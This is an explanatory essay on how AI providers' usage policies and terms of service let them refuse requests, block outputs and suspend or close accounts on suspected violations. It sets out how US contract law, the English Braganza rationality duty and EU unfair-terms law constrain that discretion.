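# How AI providers judge user intent under their usage terms

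## How AI usage terms are written and enforced

A usage policy lists what an AI provider forbids people to do with its models and what it allows only under certain conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish one as part of the contract customers accept when they sign up. Both companies monitor use with automated systems and human reviewers, and reserve the right to act against an account if they conclude that its owner has broken the rules.

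Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took its present form on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy opens with prohibitions that apply to everyone, covering areas such as weapons, malware, fraud, surveillance and the sexual exploitation of children. It then sets conditions for high-risk uses. For example, a qualified person must review the output of a tool that recommends a medical treatment or screens job applicants. The last part contains guidelines for particular products, such as consumer chatbots. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with certain government customers, including exceptions to the prohibitions that otherwise apply to everyone.

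### The documents that bind a user

Users almost always agree to a usage policy by accepting the terms of service, the main contract, which incorporates the policy and other documents by reference.

The main contract depends on the product. Anthropic applies consumer terms to its Free, Pro and Max plans, and commercial terms to its Team and Enterprise plans and its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Claude Code, a coding assistant, falls under the consumer terms when a programmer runs it through a Max plan, but under the commercial terms when they run it through the API.

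Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the usage policy, which they call the Acceptable Use Policy. They also make access conditional on the Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries where Anthropic offers its services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also incorporate both policies, along with extra terms for specific products. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, similarly require users to follow the Usage Policies, the Sharing & Publication Policy and "any other documentation, guidelines, or policies we make available to you". In the May 2025 version of OpenAI's separate Services Agreement for businesses, the customer promises not to break OpenAI's policies or let its own users break them.

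Because the contract incorporates the usage policy, a user who breaches the policy breaches the contract, and the provider can use any remedy the contract gives it. Incorporation also means that the rules can change after a user signs up. Anthropic may revise its consumer terms at its discretion, and users accept an update by continuing to use the service. OpenAI promises individuals 30 days' notice, but only of changes that materially harm them.

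When two documents conflict, the more specific one usually takes precedence. OpenAI's *Service terms*, which contain rules for individual products, override the main agreement, and Anthropic's supplemental terms do the same for the service they cover.

The terms also depend on where the user lives. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and put consumers there under the law of their own country instead of California's. Anthropic has a parallel version of its consumer terms for users who contract with its Irish company. That version covers an individual's own API key, while the version with the American company leaves API keys to the commercial terms.

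### Refusals, blocks and account actions

People often say that an AI company has "blocked" them, which can mean that the model declined a request, a separate safeguard stopped the output, or the company took action against their account.

A model learns in training to turn down certain requests. When the model itself declines, its refusal is a standard text response with no special signal attached, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*.

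A real-time safeguard is software around the model that uses classifiers, which are models that label a request or an answer as likely or unlikely to break a rule. It can cut off an answer partway through. The developer's program then receives a stop reason of "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic warns developers that a monitor built only on error rates will miss these refusals, because they arrive as successful responses.

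In Anthropic's own apps, the same event usually appears as a change of model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the topics that trigger a switch from a Fable model: offensive cybersecurity, some specialised work on building large language models, and much of "dual-use" biology, meaning questions that serve legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. A less capable Opus model then answers, with a notice to the user. If a user tries to extract the Fable model's hidden reasoning, no other model answers.

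Anthropic describes these safeguards as "intentionally broad" and concedes that they produce false positives. The classifiers check everything that enters the conversation, including files, web search results and stored memory, so a passage in a document can trigger a block even if the user's own message would not. In some categories, Anthropic charges users, including innocent ones, even for requests blocked before any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

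A block is thus poor evidence about the user, and Anthropic states in its current policy that encountering one "does not by itself indicate a violation". In an earlier version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, the company said that it might block or modify outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", which made a block sound like a finding that the user had broken the rules. The developer guide still reflects this older position, describing classifier refusals as occurring "when content violates policies".

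In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user building a work scheduler for an assembly line complained of repeated blocks. The user's last prompt before giving up was "hello!". The reply was that Cursor only passes along Anthropic's message and cannot influence the filter, and that the newer model had stricter cybersecurity safeguards. The message cited the usage policy, but nothing in the thread suggests that Anthropic suspected the user of anything.

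Action against an account is more serious than blocking a single request because it affects every later request. It is also a separate decision. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, security professionals who pass the checks get looser classifiers, but the usage policy still applies to them in full.

Although one block is not a finding against a user, a long run of flagged requests can lead to one. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes how the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* likewise links warnings for API customers to thresholds across the whole account. Neither guide gives the number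 of flagged requests required. Information about an account can also affect blocking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the things the company is using to refine its blocks.

### From a warning to a lost account

An enforcement action is anything a provider does to a user over a suspected breach. Anthropic may warn users or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. OpenAI sets out warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures in its help pages, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds several narrower restrictions. Together they make up roughly this scale:

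| Action | What it means for the user |
|---|---|
| Warning | A notice that activity on the account may conflict with the rules. At OpenAI it does not by itself restrict the account, but continued violations may. |
| Throttling | Slower or rationed service. As a related measure, OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks. |
| Limiting | Loss of a particular model or feature, such as the ability to share content. |
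| Suspension | Loss of access for a period, or until the provider restores it. |
| Termination | Permanent loss of the account. |

Providers do not have to apply these measures in order from mildest to most severe. Anthropic may suspend or terminate a consumer's access at any time without notice if it believes there has been a breach, and OpenAI offers a warning and a chance to correct the problem only for some violations. When choosing a measure, OpenAI considers factors such as legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations.

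Providers can also do more than terminate an account. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. Anthropic's policy prohibits opening a new account to get around a ban. Anthropic also reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and in its consumer terms it reserves a general right to share information about users with law enforcement.

Providers sometimes ban or restrict accounts without having found harmful use. Anthropic bans accounts created from unsupported locations. OpenAI restricts accounts that seem to have been hacked, and may disable those whose owners have not completed a required identity or age check.

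If Anthropic terminates a subscriber's account for a violation, the subscriber gets no refund. If it ends the subscription for any other reason, it refunds the unused part to customers who bought through its website. Anthropic decides whether there was a violation, so it also decides whether it keeps the fee.

Users whose accounts are terminated may also lose their conversation history. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to delete a terminated account's data. In practice, it lets banned consumers log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can retrieve, depending on the violation. In its European terms, OpenAI commits to making reasonable efforts to warn users before termination so that they can export their content, with exceptions for cases such as likely damage. Its terms for the rest of the world don't include this commitment.

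The largest loss from a suspension may be work that depends on the service. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off the company Belo, along with more than 60 accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that the staff's daily work relied on Claude's integrations, stored skills (reusable instructions for the model) and past conversations. The notice cited a policy violation without naming the rule, and Belo could contest it only through an online form. Access came back after about 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. The report draws heavily on public posts by Belo's chief executive, so it is better evidence of the damage than of the cause. Under the standard contract, Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, so Belo would have had little prospect of compensation.

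### Individuals, businesses and the people behind them

An individual on a consumer plan deals with the provider directly and is responsible for everything that happens under the account. A business has somewhat better terms. Before ending a commercial contract over a material breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice with details, and the customer can keep the contract by fixing the problem in that time. But Anthropic can suspend the service immediately and need only make reasonable efforts to give notice, so the 30-day period gives little protection to a company that depends on the model.

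Many businesses also build the model into their own products, and the end users of those products may never have opened an account with the provider. Anthropic still applies its usage policy to them. Under its commercial terms, it may suspend the business if it reasonably believes that "any User" is breaking the rules, and the business must defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise from such use. Under this wording, a small software firm could lose its access because of one abusive customer, and its other customers could then lose the product.

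OpenAI has tried to narrow that risk. The 2025 agreement lets it ask a business to suspend an offending end user's account, and OpenAI can suspend the account itself if the business is slow. It also recommends that developers who build on its API attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code that stands for one end user without revealing a name. OpenAI can then block that person instead of the whole organisation. This protects the business better than the end user, because the identifier loses all access to OpenAI's models after a high-confidence finding, and OpenAI states in its guide that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The organisation can still lose its own access after repeated violations.

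### Rules that depend on what the user meant

Some of the conduct in a usage policy is easy to recognise from the text of a conversation, but much of it is not. Anthropic forbids people to compile dossiers on others "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", but allows journalism, and a reporter and a stalker can type the same request. Anthropic also forbids searching for weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's permission. It allows the same search with permission, but that permission may exist only in a contract that the model has never processed.

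Anthropic tells users that after a safeguard blocks a message, they can edit it and try again. Its policy also forbids them to "intentionally bypass" the model's guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt to defeat the safeguards. An honest second attempt may be worded almost or exactly like a jailbreak, and the difference between them is the user's aim.

A provider cannot observe a user's intent, so it must infer that intent from the user's words, the account's history and the output of its classifiers. Yet under the contract, the provider's own conclusion is enough to trigger penalties, and the company can close the account without outside agreement. The central questions about these terms are how well a provider can judge intent and what should restrain it when it judges alone.

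## What provider discretion means in the terms

A contract gives one side discretion when it lets that side settle a question by its own judgment. If a provider may close an account when it "believes" that the user broke a rule, its right to do so depends on its belief, not on whether the user actually broke the rule. A user who later proves that they broke no rule has therefore not necessarily shown that the provider breached the contract. Under an ordinary lease, by contrast, whether a tenant damaged the flat is a question of fact, and the landlord's opinion counts for no more than the tenant's.

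AI providers have this kind of power over four questions. Suppose a security consultant uses Claude to search a client's network for weaknesses, which Anthropic allows if the network's owner has authorized it. Anthropic can decide whether the client gave permission (a finding of fact) and whether a phone call counts as authorization (an interpretation of the rule). If it concludes that the consultant broke the rule, it can choose the sanction. It can also change the rule before the consultant's next job.

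A provider can accept limits on one of these powers while keeping full discretion over another. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, now called SpaceXSI, did this in the enterprise edition of its *Terms of Service*. Customers could not submit anything that xAI "reasonably deems to be unlawful, harmful, abusive", so xAI had to judge content reasonably. But it could choose the corrective action, up to immediate termination, at its "sole discretion".

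### Interpreting, punishing and rewriting

Many rules in a usage policy use words that need considerable interpretation. Anthropic forbids users to "trivialize" graphic violence, to amplify "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a person or group, and to engage in "sustained and needless" cruelty toward its models. A crime novelist and Anthropic could disagree in good faith about whether a scene trivializes violence. Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it or anyone else to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Users cannot look up in advance what that covers, because it depends on what the company will later think of their conduct.

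A provider that can interpret its rules can also excuse people from them. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Anthropic writes some of its exceptions into the rules. Its ban on impersonation, for instance, "does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A satirist can cite that sentence to argue that there was no violation, but under Google's wording can only ask for an exception. In the post that announced the exceptions, *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said the update did not change enforcement, which suggests that it was already excusing such uses.

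Providers keep even more freedom over sanctions. Anthropic's usage policy lists possible responses but gives no criteria for choosing among them. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all state that letting a breach pass does not waive their right to act on it later, so users cannot treat a lack of reaction as permission. Anthropic also reserves the right to report to the police "at our sole discretion", in Europe as elsewhere.

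The power to change the terms varies more by region. Anthropic promises its European consumers at least 30 days' notice of changes likely to affect their use or their rights, unless the change follows from a new law or a security problem. It refunds the unused part of the subscription to those who would rather leave. Anthropic's general consumer terms contain no such promise. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the company marks a material change by updating the date at the top of the page, and users accept the change by continuing to use the service. A provider can also change the rules for one customer, as Anthropic may do for governments when it judges the safeguards adequate.

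### How sure a provider must be

Intent is a fact about the user, so the clauses that bear on it most directly are those about how the provider establishes facts. Each sets a condition the provider must meet before it acts. The table below orders these conditions from the most discretion to the least. It includes the wording that Anthropic dropped in November 2026, which *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) gives alongside its replacement. The wording of Google's general terms and Anthropic's commercial terms comes from copies kept by ConductAtlas.

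| Condition for acting | Where it appears | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| "for any reason … or no reason" | SpaceXSI, outside Europe | No reason at all, where the law allows |
| "if we suspect that you may have violated" | Anthropic, usage policy | A suspicion |
| "if we believe that you have breached" | Anthropic, consumer terms outside Europe | A belief |
| "if we determine" | OpenAI, outside Europe | A conclusion |
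| "reasonably believes or determines" | Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted by ConductAtlas | A belief with reasonable grounds |
| "if we determine, acting reasonably and objectively" | OpenAI, Europe | A conclusion that would stand up to an outsider |
| "If we learn that you have violated" | Anthropic's usage policy until November 2026, quoted by Rijo | Knowledge of an actual violation |
| "you materially or repeatedly breach" | Google's general terms, quoted by ConductAtlas | An actual breach that is serious or repeated |

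The order is partly a matter of judgment, because the clauses differ both in how confident the provider must be and in whether anyone else can check that it met the standard. A suspicion requires less confidence than a belief, and a belief requires less than a determination. A user can hardly disprove a belief, because it is a fact about the provider. The word "reasonably" helps the user because a judge or arbitrator can ask whether the evidence would have persuaded a sensible person. A clause that required a "reasonable suspicion" would set a low standard, but a user could at least argue that the provider had not met it. Whether the law adds such a limit when the contract leaves it out is a separate question.

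SpaceXSI's terms list grounds for termination but also let it suspend or discontinue a user's access for no reason, so the list hardly limits it. The grounds closely follow OpenAI's: a breach, a legal duty, or use that could cause risk or harm. SpaceXSI adds that it decides these matters "at our sole discretion" and may act without notice. An earlier consumer edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* had much the same effect, giving xAI the right to decide "not to contract with you". In Europe, SpaceXSI promises to act only on "a reasonable and valid basis", but that basis can be a change in its own finances, so a European user may lose access for reasons unrelated to anything they did.

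Anthropic can also end access without believing that the user broke the rules. Outside Europe, it can end a paid subscription "for any other reason" if it refunds the unused part, and it can suspend anyone's access at any time without notice. A belief that the user broke the rules therefore mainly saves Anthropic the refund. For European consumers, Anthropic must believe that they "materially breached" the terms to act on a breach, and it must normally give 30 days' written notice to end a subscription without such a ground.

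OpenAI's terms also let it close the account of someone who has followed every rule, if it determines that their use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". The European version has the same ground but requires OpenAI to judge the risk reasonably and objectively. Google's general terms, in ConductAtlas' copy, likewise allow action over harm that Google "reasonably" believes a user is causing, although their wording on breaches doesn't mention Google's belief.

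In Anthropic's commercial terms, the word "reasonably" clearly applies to "believes", but it is less clear whether it also applies to "determines". If it does not, Anthropic could suspend a business based on a determination without having to show that the determination was reasonable.

### From "learn" to "suspect"

Anthropic published its current usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. It is the fifth version since September 2023 and replaced one that had applied since 15 September 2025. The sentence on penalties in the enforcement paragraph used to begin "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy" and now begins "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy".

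Read literally, the old sentence applied only when a user had actually committed a violation, because Anthropic could not "learn" of one that never happened. The new sentence also covers an innocent user, as long as Anthropic really does suspect a violation. The added "may have" lowers the bar again, at least on paper, since Anthropic need only suspect that a violation is possible, though that may just be cautious drafting.

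The old wording probably protected users less than it seemed to. Anthropic's consumer terms already allowed it to close an account if it "believed" there had been a breach. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) used the verb "learn" on the same page that reported 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Many of these cases may have been simple, since the company enforces its rules on supported regions as well as those on harmful use. Still, it is hard to believe that Anthropic established a violation in every case, as "learn" implies, so "suspect" may describe its existing practice more accurately.

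The same sentence also gained new sanctions. The old version allowed Anthropic to throttle, suspend or terminate a user's access. The new one adds warning the user and limiting access, which Rijo describes as milder options. They make the lower threshold easier to defend, because a mistaken warning does little harm to an innocent user. However, Anthropic attached the same condition to every sanction, so under the policy a suspicion that would justify a warning would also justify termination. How much suspicion should be enough depends largely on how often Anthropic's detectors are wrong.

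Anthropic's new text also distinguishes blocks from violations, as described above, and points to two programmes through which professionals in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. The distinction gives users limited help, because the words "by itself" still let Anthropic count a block alongside other signs. Since suspicion is now enough, a few blocks combined with an odd pattern of use might be sufficient grounds for it.

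Under the refund rule, Anthropic still keeps the fee only when it ends access "due to a violation". A subscriber who lost an account on suspicion alone could therefore argue that Anthropic had acted for some "other reason" and owed a refund.

### Six services compared

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined six chatbots' terms from the position of an EU consumer. They chose two chatbots from established technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from outside the US (Mistral's Le Chat, from France, and DeepSeek, from China) and two from newer American companies (ChatGPT and Claude). They left xAI for later work. They reviewed 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025, and counted a linked document only if the company had made it part of the contract.

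Four annotators used a set of 59 questions about each service, its inputs and outputs, and its legal conditions. Each of the six possible pairs took one service, and both members answered the questions. They disagreed at first on 86 of about 350 answers, roughly a quarter, and an annotator with experience of legal terms resolved the differences with each pair. Copilot accounted for 24 of the disagreements and DeepSeek for 23, while Le Chat, whose terms fill a single document, had only two. The questions may have caused some of the disagreement, but it still suggests that a customer reading the terms alone, without a questionnaire, could misread them.

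All six companies make the user solely responsible for ensuring that inputs and outputs comply with the rules, and accept no liability for either. They can all suspend or terminate the service over a violation, but none explains how it assesses severity or which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. The terms specify what users may not enter or generate, but do not identify any uses that are certainly allowed.

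Pandit and colleagues accept that a generous reader could find it fair to hold users responsible for inputs, since users choose what to type. Holding them responsible for outputs is harder to justify. An output depends on how the company trained the model and on the system prompt, the instructions that the company combines with the user's message. The user controls neither and can only reword the request, so an unexpected output is poor evidence of what the user wanted. All six companies disclose that they use automated filtering or detection, but none explains its methods. A company can therefore suspend a user over text that its own model wrote, after a filter flags it for reasons the user cannot know.

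Online services used one-sided terms before chatbots existed. As Pandit and colleagues note, Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak found in 2016 that Google, Facebook and Twitter all used terms unlikely to pass the EU's test of fairness. They also found that terms commonly let providers change or end the contract unilaterally. AI terms are more distinctive in how they assign responsibility for outputs, because the user has not written the output, whereas someone who loses a Facebook account over a post has usually written the post. This makes the provider's discretion over facts matter more.

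Some guidance for users exists, but the study shows that companies have not made it part of the contract, where users could hold them to it. The study's finding that companies give no guidance does not account for documents offered only as information, which the researchers deliberately excluded. These include the help page where OpenAI lists the factors behind its choice of sanction. Pandit and colleagues add that consumers should not have to hunt for guidance.

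Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered the option of human intervention in decisions to suspend or terminate. Mistral and DeepSeek did not mention human involvement. The paper's summary table has crosses for the first four companies, but this looks like a mistake, since the text and the detailed results on the AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* page both record human involvement.

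The study found that Mistral and DeepSeek can cut off users' access for a violation, but its results do not cover how sure either company must be that a violation occurred. They do show that Mistral restricts legal disputes to France, while DeepSeek restricts them to China and applies only Chinese law, even to consumers in the EU. For most European users, DeepSeek's own judgment would therefore be final in practice, however carefully it had worded the condition for cutting off access.

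Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI all updated some of their terms or policies after Pandit and colleagues finished their research in November 2025. The researchers took a preliminary look at the new versions and concluded that several of the main problems remained. They also argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. Their reading of the contracts supports this legal claim but does not settle it.

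### How providers use the powers

The terms limit what a provider may do, but a company with very broad powers may rarely use them. Around the start of 2026, users were generating images with Grok that the European Commission had declared illegal. xAI said it would suspend them. According to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), however, little was done to stop them, and users had made at least 20,000 such images since 25 December 2025. xAI had reserved broad discretion in its terms, so a lack of contractual power is very unlikely to explain its failure to act.

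Stricter wording does not guarantee careful enforcement either. The company Belo lost more than 60 accounts in April 2026, apparently through a false positive, while Anthropic's policy still used the word "learn". Google's general terms refer to actual breaches, but the help-centre edition of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers looking for behaviour that may "suggest misuse". Internal practice determines how they get from a suggestion of misuse to a finding of breach.

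Published totals help only a little. Anthropic's total of 1.45 million bans doesn't show how many accounts it suspected but left alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how readily it acts on a suspicion.

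## How contract and consumer law limit that discretion

Courts can review a provider's decision even when the contract leaves it to the provider's judgment. How far they will go depends largely on where the user lives. American courts start from what the contract expressly permits and rarely go much further. English courts also examine the provider's reasoning. In the UK and the EU, consumers can challenge the clause itself as unfair, even if the provider has used it sensibly.

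### Good faith in the United States

Anthropic's general consumer terms choose California law. California courts, like those of most states, read an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing into every contract. Under this unwritten promise, neither side may deprive the other of the agreement's benefits. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that the covenant applies particularly where one party has discretion over the other's rights. It added that objectively unreasonable conduct can breach the covenant even without a bad motive.

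The tenant in that case still lost. It had asked to sublet its premises, and the lease allowed the landlord to respond by ending it and taking the profit from a new one. The court held that the covenant cannot forbid what a contract expressly permits.

The covenant is weaker still when a contract grants complete discretion. Warner held the rights to early recordings by the singer Tom Waits, under a contract that let it market them or not, as it chose. The production company Third Story Music sued after Warner turned down a licensing opportunity because Waits objected. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a California appeal court ruled for Warner. The court saw no need to add a duty, because the contract guaranteed Third Story Music a minimum payment and so had value even if Warner did nothing. Courts are more willing to add a duty when one side would otherwise have promised nothing.

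If Anthropic ends a user's access because it "believes" there was a breach, it must actually hold that belief. A company that invented a violation to get rid of a critic would not meet this requirement. A careless finding would be harder to challenge, though the user could cite *Carma* to argue that the company acted unreasonably. "Sole discretion" wording weakens both arguments. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which cover schools and teachers, allow it to end access "at its sole discretion if we believe there is misuse". A teacher could dispute whether Anthropic held that belief, but would struggle to dispute its choice of sanction.

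Even a consumer who proved that Anthropic's belief was dishonest might gain little. Anthropic could have ended the subscription anyway by refunding the unused part, so a court might award only that refund. AI companies may also try to invoke Section 230, the federal statute that social networks have used to defend their moderation decisions.

### What a claim is worth

Anthropic's consumer terms disclaim all damages, including direct ones, as far as the law allows. They also cap the company's total liability at the fees the user paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. The cap is $1,200 for someone paying $200 a month and $100 for someone on the free plan. On a literal reading, it would also be $100 for a user who paid for a year in advance and lost the account in the eighth month, because they paid nothing in the previous six months.

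In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but it left companies free to limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. Most mistaken bans would probably be ordinary breaches, if they were breaches at all.

Other terms favour Anthropic too. Users must cover the company's losses and legal fees arising from their "breach or alleged breach", so as written, an accusation is enough to make them liable. They also agree not to oppose a court order against them for prohibited use, and Anthropic makes no similar commitment.

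Users can go to court, but only in San Francisco, wherever they live. Many American companies instead require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute and the loser has very limited rights of appeal. OpenAI added a mandatory arbitration clause to its terms in 2023 and gave new users 30 days to opt out. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), companies have generally been able to use such clauses to stop consumers from suing as a class. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but the results are usually private, so if an arbitrator found that a ban had no reasonable basis, later banned users would probably never learn of it.

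Arbitration clauses do not keep every dispute out of court. In September 2026, a federal judge in California rejected Microsoft's attempt to force ChatGPT users to arbitrate their claims about its cloud arrangement with OpenAI, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The judge did dismiss the users' antitrust claim.

Class actions can make small losses worth suing over. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage* describes a proposed class action in which customer Karl Kahn seeks refunds for subscribers to Anthropic's $100 and $200 plans. His allegation that the plans deliver far less usage than advertised remains unproven. Banned users would find it harder to sue together, because Anthropic could argue that each ban depended on different conversations.

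### Braganza and the duty to reason properly

English law sets a stricter standard for a company that decides facts under a contract. The leading case, *Braganza v BP Shipping*, concerned a company's judgment of what a man had intended.

Renford Braganza, chief engineer on an oil tanker, disappeared in the mid-Atlantic in May 2009, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment in *Braganza (Appellant) v BP Shipping Limited and another (Respondents)* (2015). His contract ruled out death benefits if, "in the opinion of the Company", his death resulted from his "wilful act". BP had set up an inquiry to see whether its systems needed improving. The inquiry team listed six factors that suggested suicide and concluded he had most likely jumped overboard. A general manager adopted that conclusion without making any inquiries of his own, and BP refused to pay Braganza's widow.

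The trial judge could not determine how Braganza had died, but held that BP's opinion was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The Supreme Court ruled for the widow by three votes to two. It implied a term into the contract that BP must make its decision rationally, in good faith and consistently with the contract's purpose. The majority reasoned that suicide is inherently improbable, so the manager needed cogent evidence before finding that it had happened. The six factors were "straws in the wind", and he should have weighed them against Braganza's normal behaviour just before he vanished, his concern about the weather and his Catholic faith. BP could also have concluded that it was unable to form an opinion.

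A reviewer at an AI company could easily repeat the BP manager's mistake of adopting a conclusion reached for a different purpose. Real-time safeguards exist to stop dangerous outputs, so a reviewer would make this mistake by treating repeated blocks as proof of bad intent. If malicious users are rare, the reviewer needs better evidence than a pattern that innocent users also produce.

The *Braganza* test is lenient, though. *Rationality Reasonableness and Abuse* (St John's Chambers, 2018) quotes a 2013 Supreme Court judgment in which reasonableness is a standard for the outcome of someone's thinking, while rationality sets only "a minimum objective standard" for the thinking itself. A company can therefore reach a conclusion that most people would reject, as long as it considered the relevant evidence and followed some logic. Two of the five justices in *Braganza* thought that BP had met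 even the demands of that case. OpenAI's promise to judge breaches "reasonably and objectively", which covers British users, sets a stricter standard.

It is uncertain whether judges would extend *Braganza* to a chatbot subscription. BP was an employer, and employers owe their staff a duty of trust and confidence that AI companies do not owe their customers. But Varuhas (2017), in *Judicial Review beyond Administrative Law*, points out that Lady Hale, who gave the lead judgment, justified the implied term by the need to prevent abuses of power, not by what Braganza and BP had intended. On that reasoning, the term would suit almost any decision that a contract leaves to one side. The court was also concerned about conflicts of interest, especially where one party is much stronger. A provider has an obvious conflict if it keeps the subscription fee when it finds a violation.

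Strongly worded discretion clauses are less of an obstacle to legal challenges in England than in California. In *Mallone v BPB Industries* (2002), the Court of Appeal found a company's decision about an executive's share options irrational, even though the scheme gave the directors "absolute discretion".

A provider may still be able to avoid *Braganza*. English law has never required parties to act reasonably whenever they enforce their rights, according to Estates Gazette's *When are contractual terms subject to a Braganza duty*. Burges Salmon's *Time to decide how to exercise contractual discretion* describes a later case in which the court refused to imply a *Braganza* term into a mortgage, partly because mortgage lending has its own duty of good faith. A right to end a subscription without giving a reason resembles a plain contractual right more than a power to find facts. A provider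 worried about its evidence could therefore use that right instead, and the user would then have to rely on consumer law.

### The British fairness test

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 allows British consumers to challenge the clause itself. Under the Act, a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to the requirement of good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. A court that has enough information must consider whether a term is unfair, even if the consumer has not raised the issue.

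Companies cannot avoid the test by choosing foreign law for a contract closely connected with the UK. This could matter to British users of Claude, because Anthropic's European consumer terms cover only residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland. *Braganza* is less certain to help them, because it is a rule of English contract law and Anthropic's general terms specify California law.

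A schedule to the Act lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a trader end the contract at its discretion or give it the exclusive right to interpret the contract. Parliament took the test and most of the list from an EU directive, so a British court would follow much the same steps as a court in the EU.

### An "if we suspect" clause under EU law

Directive 93/13, the EU's 1993 law on unfair terms, protects consumers against standard terms they had no chance to negotiate. It does not protect businesses, so a company like Belo would have to rely on ordinary contract law. Suppose Anthropic permanently closes a French consumer's account under the sentence in its usage policy that begins "If we suspect that you may have violated".

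The court would first decide what the clause means. When a term is ambiguous, the directive requires the reading most favourable to the consumer. Anthropic's European terms, which are part of the same agreement, require a belief that the user "materially breached" them, so the consumer could argue that this stricter condition applies. If the court agreed, it might not need to decide whether the suspicion clause is fair.

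If a court read the clause as a separate power, it would next check whether the directive covers the clause. The directive exempts terms that define the main subject of the contract or set the price, provided they are in plain language. A clause on sanctions does neither. Plain language also matters for fairness, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that consumers must be able to foresee the economic consequences of a term. A user who does not know what makes Anthropic suspicious can hardly foresee when they will lose their account, even though "suspect" is an ordinary word.

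The court would then turn to the directive's annex, which lists terms that may be unfair. A consumer can begin by pointing out that a term is on the list, but that alone does not make the term unfair. Three of the entries are relevant here.

- **Point 1(f)** covers terms that allow a supplier to end the contract at its discretion when the consumer cannot do the same. Anthropic can answer that subscribers may cancel whenever they like. The same point also covers a supplier that ends the contract and keeps money for services it has not yet supplied. If Anthropic treats a suspicion as a material breach, it keeps the money and the objection is strong. If it refunds the unused part, that objection disappears.
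- **Point 1(g)** covers ending a contract of indefinite length without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds. A free account has no end date, and a subscription that renews automatically arguably has none either. Anthropic's promise of 30 days' notice to European subscribers does not apply if it alleges a material breach. Suspected work on a biological weapon would surely be a serious ground. The suspicion clause, however, applies equally to a novelist who may have "trivialized" violence.
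- **Point 1(m)** covers terms that give the supplier "the exclusive right to interpret any term of the contract". This is the weakest of the objections to Anthropic's clause. Anthropic does not claim that its reading is final, and European consumers can sue in their local courts, where a judge may read the policy differently. The objection would be stronger against a clause that left the meaning of the rules to the provider's "sole discretion".

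Pandit and colleagues also cite point 1(m), but they use its other half, which covers a supplier's right to decide whether its own service conforms to the contract. They argue that consumers must rely on AI providers to judge the quality of the service because the terms contain no measure of it. Since that argument concerns quality rather than bans, their argument about good faith applies more directly. They say providers make consumers responsible for obeying restrictions that a typical consumer struggles to understand.

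After the annex, the court would apply the directive's general test, which Parliament copied. In *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the Court of Justice explained that a court looks for an imbalance by comparing the consumer's position under the clause with their position under national law if the clause did not exist. Without a special clause, a supplier that wants to end a contract for breach generally has to show that a sufficiently serious breach occurred. Anthropic's clause sets a much lower standard, requiring only a suspicion that the user may have broken a rule.

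To judge good faith, the court asks whether a supplier that dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably expect the consumer to have agreed to the clause in individual negotiations. Many consumers might accept a short suspension while Anthropic investigated a suspected crime, but they seem very unlikely to agree to lose the account permanently on the same suspicion.

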